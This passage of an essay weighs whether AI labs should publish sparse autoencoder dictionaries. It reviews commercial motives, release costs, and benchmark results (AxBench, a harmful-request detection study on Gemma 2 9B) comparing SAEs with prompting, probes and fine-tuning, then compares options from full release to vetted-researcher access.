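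Some companies have good commercial reasons to publish. When Goodfire released its Llama SAEs, its paid service was already using them. The announcement ended by inviting companies to get in touch about their own models, so it also served as advertising. Google and Alibaba benefit when researchers choose to study Gemma and Qwen. A company with a closed model gets less of this benefit and has more to keep secret. Anthropic has cited competitive reasons for leaving details out of its SAE research.

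Preparing a release takes staff time away from other work. Lin reports that Neuronpedia paused most major changes for about two months to prepare its code for release. Neuronpedia is a whole web platform, though, and a set of weights with a good description should take much less time to prepare. Answering questions, fixing faulty files and labelling millions of latents can add a lot of work, but a lab can leave much of the labelling to others.

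### Whether dictionaries are worth the effort

AxBench is the best-known evidence that SAEs may not be worth publishing or training. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents and tested how well different methods could detect each concept in text or make the model include it in an answer. They used two layers from each of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples, 144 per concept for training and about 72 for testing detection.

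For steering, each method had to add the concept to the model's answers to 10 unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and any zero gave an overall score of zero. Half of the instructions were used to choose the steering strength and the other half to test it.

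| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

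Poor labels explain much of the weak detection result. When the researchers used the training examples to choose a latent, detection rose almost to the level of the best methods, though it was still no better than counting words. Steering did not improve. The concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, which should have given the SAEs an advantage.

Jørgensen and Hansen got better results by choosing latents more carefully. They compared each latent's activations with the tags users gave to Stack Exchange posts, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. They also filtered out latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output. On several forums, the chosen latents scored about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA, but below prompting.

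This rebuts the claim that SAE latents are generally bad for steering, but the test was easier than AxBench. Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first and then looked for a latent for each, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the concepts that had a good latent. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that AxBench used a single steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept, so that can't explain the better scores. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to a model and think it is more useful for research than in products.

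Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a problem closer to real safety work, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

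A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 latents did well on prompts similar to the training set but clearly worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe that used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the SAE loses some of the relevant information.

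This was one concept at one layer of one model, and the team said it would not have changed direction for this result alone. But other groups were also reporting disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods matched SAEs at spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic SAE research but still recommended SAEs for exploring mysterious behaviour. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls the wider loss of interest an overcorrection.

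Nine months later, the same DeepMind team released Gemma Scope 2. In the announcement, the team mentions the lower priority but says it still hoped the suite would be useful to others. The team trained the suite with a version of the Matryoshka method, which Smith and colleagues had singled out as a promising improvement.

Researchers have continued to use SAEs in 2026. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) builds on Gemma Scope 2, and *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) uses SAEs to monitor conversation topics. This shows demand for dictionaries, but it doesn't show that they beat simpler methods, since people tend to use tools they can get for free.

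The negative results are a better argument against training a large new suite than against publishing an existing one, because most of the cost comes before release. They also show what publishing achieves. Wu and colleagues found the weaknesses of Gemma Scope, and Jørgensen and Hansen found ways around some of them, because both groups could download it. A private dictionary could have the same weaknesses without anyone outside the company knowing.

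### Between full release and secrecy

A lab that doesn't want to publish everything has several other options.

| Option | What outsiders can verify | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Full release for an open-weight model | Nearly everything, including accuracy, labels and steering | No way to take the files back; slightly easier misuse |
| Dictionaries for open models only | Whether the lab's method works on another model | Readers may assume that the results also hold for the closed model |
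| Query access to a closed model | Chosen labels and claims, within the service's limits | Misuse of steering; the company can close the service |
| Access for vetted researchers | Most claims about the closed model | Leaks; the lab may choose friendly reviewers |
| Delayed release | Nearly everything, if the model's weights also become public | Results come too late to affect how people use the model |

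The safest choice for a company with a closed model is to release dictionaries only for open models, as several have done. Query access lets outsiders test the closed model itself, but it may not last. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* gained a note saying that the company's SAE demo and API were deprecated. Researchers who downloaded the published SAEs can keep using them, but those who relied on the API need another way to repeat their experiments. A company that offers query access could reduce this problem by promising to keep the service running for a fixed period. It could also let everyone look up active latents but allow only approved users to steer with them, since steering is riskier.

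Vetted researchers can go much further. Working on the company's machines, they could run a private dictionary on their own prompts, search for texts where a label fails, and test whether a supposed warning latent really gives a warning. This is the only option in the table that would let outsiders check most claims about a closed model while people are still using it. If the company picks the researchers and can block publication, their approval means little. An independent body should choose them, and they should be free to publish negative results after a short security review.

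Delaying publication makes sense when a lab wants time to look for dangerous uses or to share a dictionary with a few trusted groups first. Six months would be enough for most of these checks. Even open releases often arrive late. For example, Google described Gemma 3 in March 2025 and released Gemma Scope 2 that December. For a closed model, a delay achieves little unless the company eventually releases the model too.

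For an open-weight model, it is usually best to release all the dictionaries, perhaps leaving out the latents that the lab uses for monitoring. A company with a closed model should publish its method along with dictionaries for an open model. Whenever it bases a safety claim on a private dictionary, it should give vetted researchers access to that dictionary.
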